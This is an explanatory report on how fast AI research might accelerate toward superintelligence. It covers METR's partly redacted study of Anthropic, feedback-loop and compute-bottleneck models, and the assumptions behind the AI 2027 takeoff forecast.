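Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, along with much of METR's analysis of what might hold back further progress. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who said that revealing what drives the speedup would give competitors a roadmap. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis. He agreed with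 many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI is speeding up the research.

Full disclosure wouldn't fix all of the index's weaknesses. Infobae reports that METR itself warns that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to verify and may exaggerate real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, in which case some of the apparent acceleration is a return to normal. Noahpinion adds that Anthropic built the index itself and that readers have to guess how far to trust data they can't see. METR's conclusions carry some extra weight because, according to Mowshowitz, its team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration.

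*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, by a pseudonymous blogger, explains the timing differently. OpenAI's models began gaining ECI points about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models didn't speed up until late 2025, when they did so by a similar factor and caught up with the leaders. If AI assistance had caused the second speedup, one might expect the whole industry to have doubled its pace again and to be moving four times as fast as before 2024, but it isn't. Anthropic may have adopted large-scale training for reasoning later than OpenAI did.

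That would explain why capability still grows faster, since OpenAI's higher rate also lasted. It would also mean that AI caused much less than 80 percent of the acceleration. METR had data on Anthropic's pretraining and reinforcement learning, the method behind reasoning models, and should have been able to tell whether a change in training was responsible. It is hard to judge how well METR did this, because Anthropic redacted so much of the evidence.

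*dprkay's Shortform* (2026) replots METR's graph and finds that a jump at Mythos, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, also fits the scores well. dprkay expects some delay between a new model's arrival and its effect on research. If so, a model that finished training in September or October can't have contributed much to the acceleration METR measured in October.

These objections weaken the claim about AI's share more than the claim that Anthropic sped up. A multiplier of about 2 for software research is a reasonable central estimate from METR's evidence, though one as low as 1.2 is still plausible. Mowshowitz records that several forecasters nevertheless came to expect full automation of AI research sooner because of the report.

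### When one ECI point pays for the next

Anthropic's training compute grew throughout the period METR studied, so the doubled pace doesn't prove that progress can now accelerate by itself. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress would keep accelerating after compute and human staff stopped growing if each extra ECI point raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent.

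Three factors determine whether the loop is strong enough:

- how much harder each further gain in software efficiency is to find
- how many ECI points a gain in efficiency adds
- how much more productive research becomes with each ECI point

Suppose a doubling of efficiency adds *p* points and each point raises research productivity by a fraction *g*. Productivity then rises by a factor of $(1+g)^p$ with each doubling. Progress accelerates if this is more than the factor by which the work gets harder, which is $2^{\beta}$ in Jones's equation:

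$$(1+g)^{p} > 2^{\beta}$$

By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, a tenfold gain in effective compute adds about 15 ECI points, so a doubling adds about 4.5. If each point raises research productivity by 15 percent, 4.5 points make research 1.9 times as productive. That exactly offsets the rising difficulty if each doubling takes 1.9 times as much work as the last, which corresponds to a β of about 0.9. This β is chosen here to reproduce their threshold, and a different β would change the threshold.

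Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain has been about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared. At that rate, in the same example, doubling efficiency makes research only about 1.5 times as productive, while the next doubling takes 1.9 times as much work, so with compute and staff fixed, each doubling would take about a quarter longer than the one before. They conclude that AI progress was probably not yet self-sustaining, though the gain per point had been rising and could pass the threshold soon.

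Research productivity doubles every eight ECI points at 9 percent and every five at 15 percent, so the change is smaller than it may seem.

The evidence for the 9 percent figure is weak, however, because it comes from engineers' reports of their own productivity. At the recent rate of about 15 ECI points a year, the figure implies that AI multiplies research productivity by 3.6 every year. Neither METR's experiments with programmers nor its study of Anthropic found a gain that large for research as a whole. If engineers overstate their gains, as METR thinks they usually do, the true return is below 9 percent and the loop is further from sustaining itself.

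Cunningham and colleagues say it would help most if companies published how fast their algorithmic efficiency grows, how they divide research spending among staff, data and compute, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. METR saw several of these figures at Anthropic, but the company withheld much of the detail from the public.

### Naam's case for a weaker loop

Naam argued in September that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, it would need to be only about 1.7 times stronger, with the gain in research productivity per ECI point rising from 9 to 15 percent. If Naam measures strength the same way, and 15 percent is enough, Naam's estimate corresponds to a current gain of 1.5 to 3 percent per point.

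| Gain per ECI point | Growth in research productivity over 15 points | How much stronger the loop must be |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 1.25 times | 10 times |
| 3% | 1.6 times | 5 times |
| 9% | 3.6 times | 1.7 times |
| 15% | 8.1 times | at the threshold |

The two sides start from different evidence about what AI contributes. Cunningham and colleagues use engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. Naam gives more weight to what AI can reliably finish alone, which at OpenAI was still only short research tasks. Self-reports probably overstate AI's effect on research, while unassisted success probably understates it because it leaves out AI's contribution to work that a person supervises.

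Naam also expects steeply diminishing returns, with each gain in AI capability producing less of a speedup and requiring far more compute and money. Cunningham and colleagues include diminishing returns in their model but stress that the gain per point has been rising. For Naam to be right, that rise would have to stop, or the difficulty of finding ideas would have to grow fast enough to cancel it.

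Naam and METR disagree partly because they looked at different models. According to Noahpinion's summary, Naam saw no sign by September that AI progress as a whole had accelerated. METR's report came out two months later and included unreleased models that Naam couldn't have seen. It also covered only one company, while public scores for the whole industry had shown a much smaller change since 2025.

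METR's result can be put on the same scale, but only roughly. The midpoints of the two periods METR compared are about 16 months apart, and in that time Anthropic's models gained around 27 points on the company's own index. If AI's help made software research about 2.1 times as fast over those 27 points, the average gain was a little under 3 percent a point. Assuming that Anthropic's points are about the same size as Epoch's, that is at the upper end of Naam's range and well below 9 percent.

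So METR's finding, which alarmed many readers, fits Naam's estimate of the loop better than the one from Cunningham and colleagues. But the calculation averages over a period when AI agents improved a lot, so the most recent points may have added much more than 3 percent each. It also ignores the delay before a new model affects research. If the AI that helped in April 2026 was mostly several months old, fewer points produced the same speedup, so each added more.

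## What could slow or stop the acceleration

Even if AI speeds up research enough for progress to sustain itself, this feedback could later weaken. AI adds labour, but research also needs chips for experiments, data for training, and months to train each new model. Any of these could limit progress, as could decisions by companies or governments.

### Compute for experiments

Suppose a company has 100 researchers and enough chips for 100 experiments a month. If testing an idea always takes one researcher and one experiment, hiring another 100 researchers achieves nothing, because they have no chips to work with. Researchers and experiments are then perfect *complements*. But if a researcher can work out by careful thought what an experiment would have shown, each new researcher does the work of one experiment, and hiring another 100 raises output from 200 units a month to 300. The two are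 then perfect *substitutes*, and output keeps rising as long as the company keeps hiring.

Real research lies somewhere between these extremes. Economists describe the position with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 0 for perfect complements and rises as the inputs become easier to swap. The usual formula, with equal weight on labour *L* and compute *K*, is

$$\text{speed} = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = 1 - \frac{1}{\sigma}$$

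The table shows how many times faster research goes when labour grows and compute doesn't.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | no limit |

If σ is below 1, fixed compute caps the speed of research however many AI researchers there are. Ho and Whitfill used a σ of exactly 1 in their correction for fixed compute, which cut *r* to a third. The σ of 0.71 is an estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing. Epoch AI has used it to argue that an explosion would soon fizzle out, as Davidson recounts in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a note for the research organisation Forethought.

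In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ for AI research itself. They collected 27 company-years of data on wages, staff numbers, chip prices and estimated compute from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over that decade. How much a company raised its compute per employee in response indicates whether it treated the two as substitutes (a large rise) or complements (little change).

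Two versions of the calculation gave opposite answers. The first counts raw compute and gives a σ of 2.58, so labour can easily replace compute. The second counts how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so quickly that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation got cheaper. This version gives a σ of −0.10. σ can't be negative in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a true value of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more large experiments.

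Both estimates are uncertain. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they relied on one press report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. That assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate falls to 0.89 when they calculate compute prices differently. They call that result qualitatively similar, but it is below the dividing line of 1, which means that research would have a maximum speed. That maximum would be high, at roughly 300 times the current speed if labour and compute have equal weight.

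The dispute is largely about whether researchers need experiments near the size of the largest models. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. If small tests are usually that informative, better algorithms let researchers run more of them on the same chips, because each test at a given level of ability takes less compute. Davidson adds that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade, because training runs have grown faster than the world's stock of chips, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed.

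This is good evidence against a σ near zero. It is weaker evidence that small tests are enough, because developers were also building larger models throughout that decade and could see which ideas worked at full size. Small tests can also miss inventions whose advantage grows with scale. In a later essay on data, Forethought accepts that algorithmic progress might be only half as fast if training compute stopped growing, and that this could very plausibly block an explosion by halving *r*. Halving *r* would put all the central estimates for chess, computer vision and language models below 1.

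Davidson guesses that σ lies between about 0.83 and 1, which would mean compute holds research back mainly in the later stages of an explosion. The table supports this for a tenfold increase in labour, where the two values give nearly the same speed. With a thousand times the labour, research is three times as fast at a σ of 1 as at 0.83. Davidson gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year.

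To learn more with little effort, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. If doubling either one alone would help very little, researchers and compute are strong complements.

### The time it takes to train a model

A leading model takes about three months to train, and many improvements have no effect until someone trains a model that includes them. Davidson's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) concludes that retraining would delay an intelligence explosion but not prevent it.

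He roughly estimates that, ignoring retraining, software efficiency must double five times before progress becomes twice as fast. To make the whole cycle twice as fast, developers must also halve the training time, which they can do by using one further doubling of efficiency to finish the same training run sooner instead of training a better model. This raises the total to six doublings. If the first doubling takes a month, the formula reaches infinity after 9.2 months instead of 7.7, about 20 percent later. The delay is proportionally larger when progress accelerates more sharply. If one doubling would have been enough to double the pace, retraining raises that to two, and the time to infinity goes from 2 months to 3.4.

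Davidson also built a spreadsheet model in which AI suddenly takes over research while training runs are still long. The first doubling of software takes two to six weeks, depending on the row.

| Doublings before the pace doubles | Months to infinity without retraining | With a first training run of 30 days | With a first training run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
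| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the explosion two to three and a half times as long if training runs are still long when it begins. The simpler argument gives an increase of 20 percent because it assumes that developers gradually shorten their training runs as AI takes over the research, so the runs are already brief when progress becomes very fast. Davidson thinks an explosion lasting less than ten months is unlikely if training runs still take about three months at the start.

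The spreadsheet may underestimate the delay. In it, the company keeps training the same AI with better and better algorithms, so the original 100 days of training are never wasted. A company that had to train each model from scratch could take longer. Both calculations also set no minimum length for training runs. If there is one, progress settles into the fast but steady exponential growth that Ord expects once the generation time stops shrinking.

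But some improvements need no new training run. Within days, developers can give a model better tools or instructions, or make it run faster. Enough progress of this kind would shorten the explosion again, though Davidson doesn't include it in his model.

### Data, and answers that a computer can check

AI improves fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer. A developer can have a model attempt a huge number of mathematics problems, keep the solutions that pass the check and train the next model on them. In games, the score serves as the check, and DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours of training by playing at enormous speed. Ord warns that performance may level off on tasks that have no automatic check. Even with unlimited effective compute, an AI might then not surpass people at every kind of intellectual work.

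Much of AI research itself is hard to check in this way. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Tom Reed, formerly of the research group GovAI, says that AI research consists of many skills that people learn from experience and rarely write down, such as judging which experiment is worth running or managing a huge computing cluster. He suspects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, it would take months to collect enough recordings, and the first attempt to train AI on them would fail. He expects delays like these to add several years to a takeoff.

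Companies can pay experts to produce more data, and their spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year, but the number of experts they can hire is limited. Peter McIntyre's company, Trajectory Labs, builds training environments for AI developers, including some that teach models to resist hidden malicious instructions. Designing those requires specialists in attacking AI systems, and he says there are too few good ones. He told Transformer that anyone who tries to go faster will "just produce slop".

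Forethought identifies two data problems that get worse once AI passes the human level. The first is improving data quality. Developers currently do this by filtering out bad text and recording what skilled people do, but no person can demonstrate skills beyond the human level. AI would have to create the better examples itself, for instance by thinking for a long time about each one. The second problem is that new inventions come without explanations. Today's models understand the transformer because people have written millions of articles, tutorials and programs about it. If an AI invents a replacement, there will be no such material about it, and the next AI may be worse at working with the new method than with the old one.

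Neither problem necessarily stops progress from accelerating. Suppose that successive steps would have taken 12, 8.4 and 5.9 months, and that poor data makes each one 50 percent longer. They would then take 18, 12.6 and 8.8 months, so the takeoff is longer but each step is still quicker than the last. This assumes the delay is proportionally the same at every step, which nobody has tested. If good examples become harder to make or check as AI gets better, later steps could be delayed more than earlier ones, and the acceleration could stop.

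The stronger reply to Reed is that AI may come to need less data. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, which shows that much faster learning is possible. If an automated researcher discovered how to make AI learn as efficiently as a person, AI wouldn't need millions of recordings of each job. Reed doubts that automated researchers would discover this, because inventing new approaches is probably one of the things they will be worst at.

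### Faster AI research without broader ability

An explosion only requires AI to get better at improving AI. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish *narrow* ability, which helps find better algorithms, from *broad* ability, which makes AI useful in the wider economy. Only narrow ability feeds back into improving AI, so algorithms could improve faster and faster while broad ability lagged behind.

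They express the condition using the loop's elasticities. Suppose the feedback through algorithms and narrow ability adds up to 1.2, above the threshold of 1, so algorithmic progress accelerates. Suppose also that broad ability depends less on algorithms as they improve, because it needs data that better algorithms can't replace. If each 1 percent gain in efficiency weakens that dependence by 0.3 percent, the total for broad ability is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9. This is below the threshold, so growth in broad ability slows even as algorithmic progress accelerates.

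AI could become superhuman at optimising code and solving mathematics problems but still be worse than a good professional at work with no clear measure of success. This is already somewhat true, as AI does much better at mathematics than at designing useful evaluations for METR.

Even the narrow acceleration might be brief if AI speeds up only parts of the research. Suppose training a model takes ten units of compute, five for a process that AI can improve and five for one it can't. If AI reduced the first five units to zero, training would still take the other five, so efficiency would only double. Similarly, if the code that runs on a chip already achieves half of the chip's maximum speed, research can make the code at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", which look like the start of an explosion and then fade.

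Narrow progress could also become broad. A research system trying to raise its benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from few examples and keeps learning while people use it. Forethought makes a similar case by distinguishing a trained network from the method that trained it. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but AlphaZero's training method worked for both games. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel doubts that a method developed on digital tasks would transfer so well. He expects AI to need enormous numbers of expert demonstrations in every field.

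### Ceilings

Ord lists six kinds of ceiling that AI might reach. He doesn't say which are below Einstein level, so the last column of the table is this report's judgment, based on the evidence discussed below the table.

| Kind of ceiling | How it would limit AI | Could it bind before Einstein level? |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | even a perfect reasoner needs experiments and can't predict chaotic events | no |
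| Available resources | the solar system has only one star to supply energy | no |
| Type of hardware | the best silicon chip may be far from the physical limit | probably not |
| Type of algorithm | the best neural network may waste much of its compute | possibly |
| Training data | some knowledge is missing from any data AI can obtain | possibly |
| The first AI | flaws in the starting system could stall the process early | possibly |

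Neither the nature of intelligence nor a shortage of energy prevents AI from reaching Einstein's level, since his brain was a physical object that used about as much power as a dim light bulb. Hardware probably doesn't prevent it either, because Eth and Davidson expect developers to train the first AI that can automate research with orders of magnitude more computation than a human brain performs while growing up. If that AI falls short of Einstein, it will more likely be because it uses its computation badly than because it has too little.

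The brain is much weaker evidence against low ceilings on algorithms and data. It shows that some design can reach Einstein level, but not that a neural network trained mostly on text can. If one of those ceilings is below Einstein level, the first interval lasts until researchers find a different approach, and earlier fast progress can't be used to predict how long that will take. Ceilings above Einstein level affect only the second interval, from the best human minds to systems far beyond them. Ord adds that two intelligence explosions could end at different levels, since each could reach a different ceiling.

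### More copies or better minds

The easiest way to add research labour is to run more copies of an AI. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Extra copies use chips that could otherwise run experiments, so if compute for experiments is already scarce, they make the shortage worse.

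Cunningham and colleagues also give a rough way to estimate how many copies of a weaker AI could match one copy of a stronger one. Estimates from 2023 imply that a gain of one ECI point is equivalent to using 16 to 35 percent more compute to run the AI. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 24 points more than GPT-5, so by this estimate between about 40 and 1,300 copies of GPT-5 could do the work of one copy of Fable 5.2. The range is wide because small differences compound over 24 points, and the estimates combine two studies of older models on different tasks.

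The best-known success of a large group of AI agents is OpenAI's proof for the Navier–Stokes problem. It suggests that copies can divide up a hard problem that has already been stated precisely. But without a comparison to the same system running as far fewer copies, or to a better system running alone, the result doesn't show how much the number of copies contributed.

Some evidence suggests that better researchers matter more than additional ones. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if everyone in the field were as good as its best employee instead of the median one. Forethought reports that the median guess was a sixfold speedup. With the manufacturing value of σ, even an unlimited number of average researchers would give only a 5.7-fold speedup. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they suggest that estimates based on the number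 of workers could understate how much a more intelligent AI would speed up progress.

The order of events could matter. If AIs become more numerous before they become much more intelligent, research could speed up on problems that people already know how to state, while AI stays well short of Einstein level. If the extra copies then found a way to make AI more intelligent, shortages of compute and data would slow research less, because a better researcher learns more from each experiment.

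### Deliberate slowing

People can also choose to slow AI down, and in 2026 they briefly did. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI stopped training its latest models in late September and said it would resume once it was confident that it had better safeguards.

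A delay of a few weeks would be a substantial part of a three-month takeoff but would hardly matter to one that lasts a decade. Its effect also depends on which work stops. If a company pauses only training, its researchers can keep looking for better algorithms and use them when training resumes, so the pause may set progress back by less than its own length.

Longer-lasting rules could change the shape of a takeoff. Ord mentions monthly speed limits on gains in capability and compulsory pauses when AI reaches certain levels. If a limit allowed capability to double only once a month, a thousandfold gain would take at least ten months, however strong the feedback was. Eth and Davidson suggest that people might produce a similar effect without planning to, by imposing restrictions when progress seemed frighteningly fast and lifting them when it seemed too slow, much as governments tightened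 and loosened lockdowns during the COVID pandemic. AI would then improve at a roughly steady exponential rate, even though the returns to research were high enough for an explosion.

Political resistance can also slow AI progress indirectly. Cunningham and colleagues note that even small obstacles to releasing models reduce revenue, leaving companies less to spend on chips. They think the Trump administration's reaction to Mythos, after its earlier hands-off approach, is a reason to take such barriers more seriously.

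Most estimates of how long a takeoff would last don't account for people choosing to slow it. Eth and Davidson say that, unless they indicate otherwise, they describe what happens if companies follow their short-term interests and social factors don't slow progress. A takeoff estimated at six months on that basis could take much longer if people intervened.

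## Estimates that divide years of human research by a speed-up

If people would need ten years to make an advance without AI, and AI makes their research 20 times as fast, the advance takes six months. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, used this kind of division to estimate the time from AI that can do all the coding in AI research to superintelligence. Their median estimate is about a year.

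They wrote the forecast to support *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its own research. The forecast takes the scenario's starting date of March 2027 as given and holds training compute fixed from then on. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) later added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI and that their medians were somewhat later.

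### The milestones

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | the coding in AI research, as well as the best human coder | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | all of AI research, as well as the best human researcher | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, far better than the best human researcher | 250 |
| Superintelligence | every cognitive task, far better than the best human | 2,000 |

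For the coder and both kinds of researcher, the company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies as it has human researchers, with each copy finishing tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best person.

Kokotajlo and Lifland define "far better" by the gap between the company's best researcher and its median one. The superintelligent researcher's lead over the best is twice that gap, measured in doublings. If the best researcher's work is worth three times the median researcher's, the superintelligent researcher's is worth nine times the best's. Superintelligence must meet a similar standard at every cognitive task, compared with the best and median professionals in each field.

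The progress multiplier here covers software progress only.

### From human years to calendar months

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long each step would take a fixed human staff with a fixed supply of chips. They estimated 4 years for the step from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher, with a 15 percent chance that it takes no time because the coder is already good enough. They estimated 19 years from superhuman to superintelligent researcher, and another 95 from there to superintelligence.

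Dividing 19 years by 25 gives nine months, and dividing by 250 gives less than one month. The answer lies in between, because the multiplier rises from 25 to 250 along the way. If it grows by a constant factor for each human year of progress, *Y* human years take

$$T = Y \times \frac{1/m_1 - 1/m_2}{\ln(m_2/m_1)}$$

calendar years, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the multipliers at the start and the end. From superhuman to superintelligent researcher, this gives

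$$19 \times \frac{1/25 - 1/250}{\ln 10} \approx 0.30 \text{ years, or 3.6 months}$$

and from superintelligent researcher to superintelligence

$$95 \times \frac{1/250 - 1/2000}{\ln 8} \approx 0.16 \text{ years, or 1.9 months.}$$

The medians from Kokotajlo and Lifland's own simulation are also 0.3 and 0.16 years, or about 3.6 and 1.9 months. They describe the multiplier as rising exponentially over time, which could instead mean that it grows by a constant factor each calendar month. But that would give 2.3 and 1.4 months, which doesn't match their results.

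The formula gives 4.8 months for the step from coder to researcher. The 15 percent chance of no delay lowers the median to about 4 months, which again agrees with the simulation.

The three steps add up to between nine and ten months, but the forecast's median dates are 13 months apart:

- superhuman coder in March 2027
- superhuman researcher in July 2027
- superintelligent researcher in November 2027
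- superintelligence in April 2028

Each step has a small chance of taking extremely long, so the median total time is usually longer than the sum of the steps' median times. AI goes from coder to superintelligence in nine months in the faster of the scenario's two endings.

The range around the medians is very wide. The next table applies the formula to the ends of Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80 percent intervals, leaving out the chance that the coder already qualifies as a researcher.

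| Step | Human years: low, median, high | Calendar time: low, median, high |
|---|---|---|
| Coder to superhuman researcher | 1.5, 4, 10 | 1.8 months, 4.8 months, 12 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent researcher | 2.3, 19, 380 | 13 days, 3.6 months, 5.9 years |
| Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence | 2.4, 95, 1,000,000 | 1.5 days, 1.9 months, about 1,700 years |

The forecast lists an upper limit of 56 years for the middle row. This is probably a misprint for 5.6, since the forecast's table of dates puts the late end of the range at 2034. Kokotajlo and Lifland think a million years is probably too high, but they find it conceivable that software progress on fixed chips would slow dramatically before reaching superintelligence.

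Even these ranges understate the uncertainty, because the simulation treats the multipliers as known and the results depend heavily on them. The last step takes five times as much human work as the one before it but about half the calendar time, because research is ten times as fast by then. If the multiplier stopped rising at 25, the two steps after the superhuman researcher would take 4.6 years instead of five and a half months.

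### How the authors arrived at 19 and 95 years

The 19 years follow from a guess about an easier step, from an AI that matches the company's median researcher to one that matches its best:

1. By the time AI matches the median researcher, people will have done about 10 years of research, counted at the 2025 pace.
2. People alone would need about 5 more years to bring AI up to the level of the best researcher. The total rises from 10 to 15, a factor of 1.5.
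3. The superintelligent researcher is twice as far beyond the best as the best is beyond the median. If each doubling of total research improves AI by the same factor, the total must grow by another factor of 1.5 twice over, from 15 to about 34.
4. The difference between 34 and 15 is 19 years.

For the 5 years in step 2, they mostly relied on their estimate for turning a superhuman coder into a superhuman researcher. They thought the coder might need only new training environments, which people could build in about two years. It might instead need much more training compute or a new scientific idea, and they guessed that either would take about five years. They expected such obstacles to last years rather than decades, because researchers had overcome many similar ones in the previous decade.

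To get from there to superintelligence, they assumed one and a half further jumps of the same size. This includes becoming superhuman outside AI research, which they thought would be fairly easy for an AI already so good at research. Each full jump multiplies the total research by 2.25, so one and a half jumps raise it from 34 years to 114, adding 80. Their simulation, which draws the inputs at random, gives a median of 95.

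Everything after step 2 therefore depends heavily on the 5 years, for which their 80 percent interval is 1 to 25 years. The 5-year guess also implies a value of *r*, the returns to software research. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that AI at the level of the best researcher speeds up progress about five times as much as AI at the median level. If adding half as much research as people had already done is enough to produce that fivefold gain, *r* is about 4.

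| Human years from median to best researcher | Implied *r* | Human years from superhuman to superintelligent researcher | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 2.3 | 13 days |
| 5 | 4 | 19 | 3.6 months |
| 10 | 2.3 | 60 | 11 months |
| 25 | 1.3 | 394 | 6.2 years |
| 28 | 1.2 | 521 | 8.1 years |

The last row sets *r* to 1.2, the value Tom Davidson had reached by the time of the forecast, and the step then takes eight years instead of a few months. Most published central estimates of *r* lie between 0.8 and 1.9, so the forecast's short median depends on returns at least twice as high as those estimates.

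Kokotajlo and Lifland defend the higher value by arguing that the usual estimates measure progress in the wrong direction. Researchers usually measure how much less compute a new algorithm needs to match an old result. Measuring how much more compute the old algorithm would need to match a new result might give a far larger number. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years without playing as well as the best chess programs. Davidson doubled his estimate of *r* to allow for this, but they think he should have raised it more. Their argument is reasonable, but it doesn't establish a value near 4, because they had no measurements of how much more compute old algorithms would need.

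### How they chose the multipliers

A superhuman coder would write code perhaps 100 times as fast as the company's staff, but it would still have to wait for experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland listed ways in which faster coding could help, such as catching bugs before an experiment runs, and multiplied their guesses to get a speed-up of 5.8, which they rounded down to 5.

For the superhuman researcher they tried three methods. Extending the list of guesses gave 417, which they rejected as too high. The other two methods gave 26 and 24:

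- One method starts with staff who work 30 times as fast. They have a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of thought, and informal polls suggested that this would cut the gain to about sevenfold. More copies multiply it by 3 and better researchers by 2.5, while a lack of diversity among the copies roughly halves it.
- The other method uses five current or former employees of AI companies, who had guessed how much faster AI would progress with 30 copies of every colleague, each working 30 times as fast. Their answers averaged about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this to get software progress alone, then multiplied by 2.5 for better researchers.

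They found it reassuring that these two results nearly agreed. But both use the factor of 2.5 from the same survey of eight researchers, mostly friends of theirs.

The multiplier of 250 comes from the same survey. Its median answer was that a company would progress 3.25 times as fast if all its staff were as good as its best researcher at choosing and interpreting experiments. The superintelligent researcher is two such steps above the best human, so multiplying 25 by 3.25 twice gives roughly 250. The figure of 2,000 for superintelligence is a similar extrapolation, lowered to allow for diminishing returns.

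Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch also estimated the step from superhuman to superintelligent researcher. Their combined median was 11.5 human years, less than Kokotajlo and Lifland's 19, but they expected the step to take a calendar year. This implies an average speed-up of about 12, compared with about 64 in the original forecast.

### Criticisms and replies

A common objection is that tasks AI can't speed up will limit the whole process. If collecting data from people takes 10 percent of researchers' time and AI can't shorten it, research can become at most ten times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that AI can also make research better. If it picks experiments that are twice as informative, research advances twice as fast even if each experiment takes just as long. Progress could therefore exceed the tenfold limit, but AI would need to become extremely good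 at picking experiments to reach a multiplier of 250.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued that *r* is probably near or below 1 once the need for data and experiments is included, in which case an explosion would die out before software became ten times as efficient. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that their multipliers account for scarce compute and that they expect *r* to stay well above 1. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about *r*, and the published measurements so far are closer to Erdil and Barnett's view.

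Others doubt that the multiplier can rise so high. Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that it must level off somewhere, but they see no sign of a limit near the level of the best human researchers, who in their survey were far ahead of merely good ones. A high limit would also change the estimate little. By the formula, capping the multiplier at 1,000 instead of 2,000 adds only a few days, and with a cap of 250, going from superhuman researcher to superintelligence takes about eight months instead of five and a half. It would take years only if the cap were much lower.

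Some readers objected that the project's models mainly put its authors' existing beliefs into numbers, so the models shouldn't persuade anyone who didn't already expect an intelligence explosion. The authors largely agree. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the takeoff forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment, which they consider unavoidable because there is so little evidence. In their RAND report, Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions test influential takeoff models and compare the models' predictions with what actually happens.

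### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replaced the forecast with a larger simulation. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025) describes three stages:

1. AI takes over coding. The stage ends with an *automated coder*, which can replace a company's entire coding staff.
2. AI improves at *research taste*, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. The stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which makes the human researchers obsolete.
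3. AI improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence, passing superintelligence on the way if progress doesn't stall first.

The new model calculates the speed of research from labour, compute for experiments and research taste, and updates it as AI improves, so nobody has to guess how many years people would need for each step. In the fastest simulated takeoffs, better taste alone is enough to make each doubling of ability quicker than the last. This happens if taste improves faster than good ideas become harder to find. Otherwise the acceleration can die out until the company gets more chips. Many of the model's inputs are still based on its developers' intuition.

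The results are less extreme than the original median. With Lifland's inputs, the model gave a 26 percent chance of going from automated coder to superintelligence in under a year, and a 43 percent chance of doing so in under three years. He raised these to 30 and 60 percent, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip production and the wider economy. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Kokotajlo's median for the interval was about one year and Lifland's about two.

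Their dates for the start of the takeoff moved much more. The December model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model had. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's median moved earlier by a similar amount, to mid-2030.

A weakness of these dates was that they depended on METR's time horizons. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) showed that changing one input, whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, could move the predicted date of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. It described time horizons as too poorly defined to settle that question.

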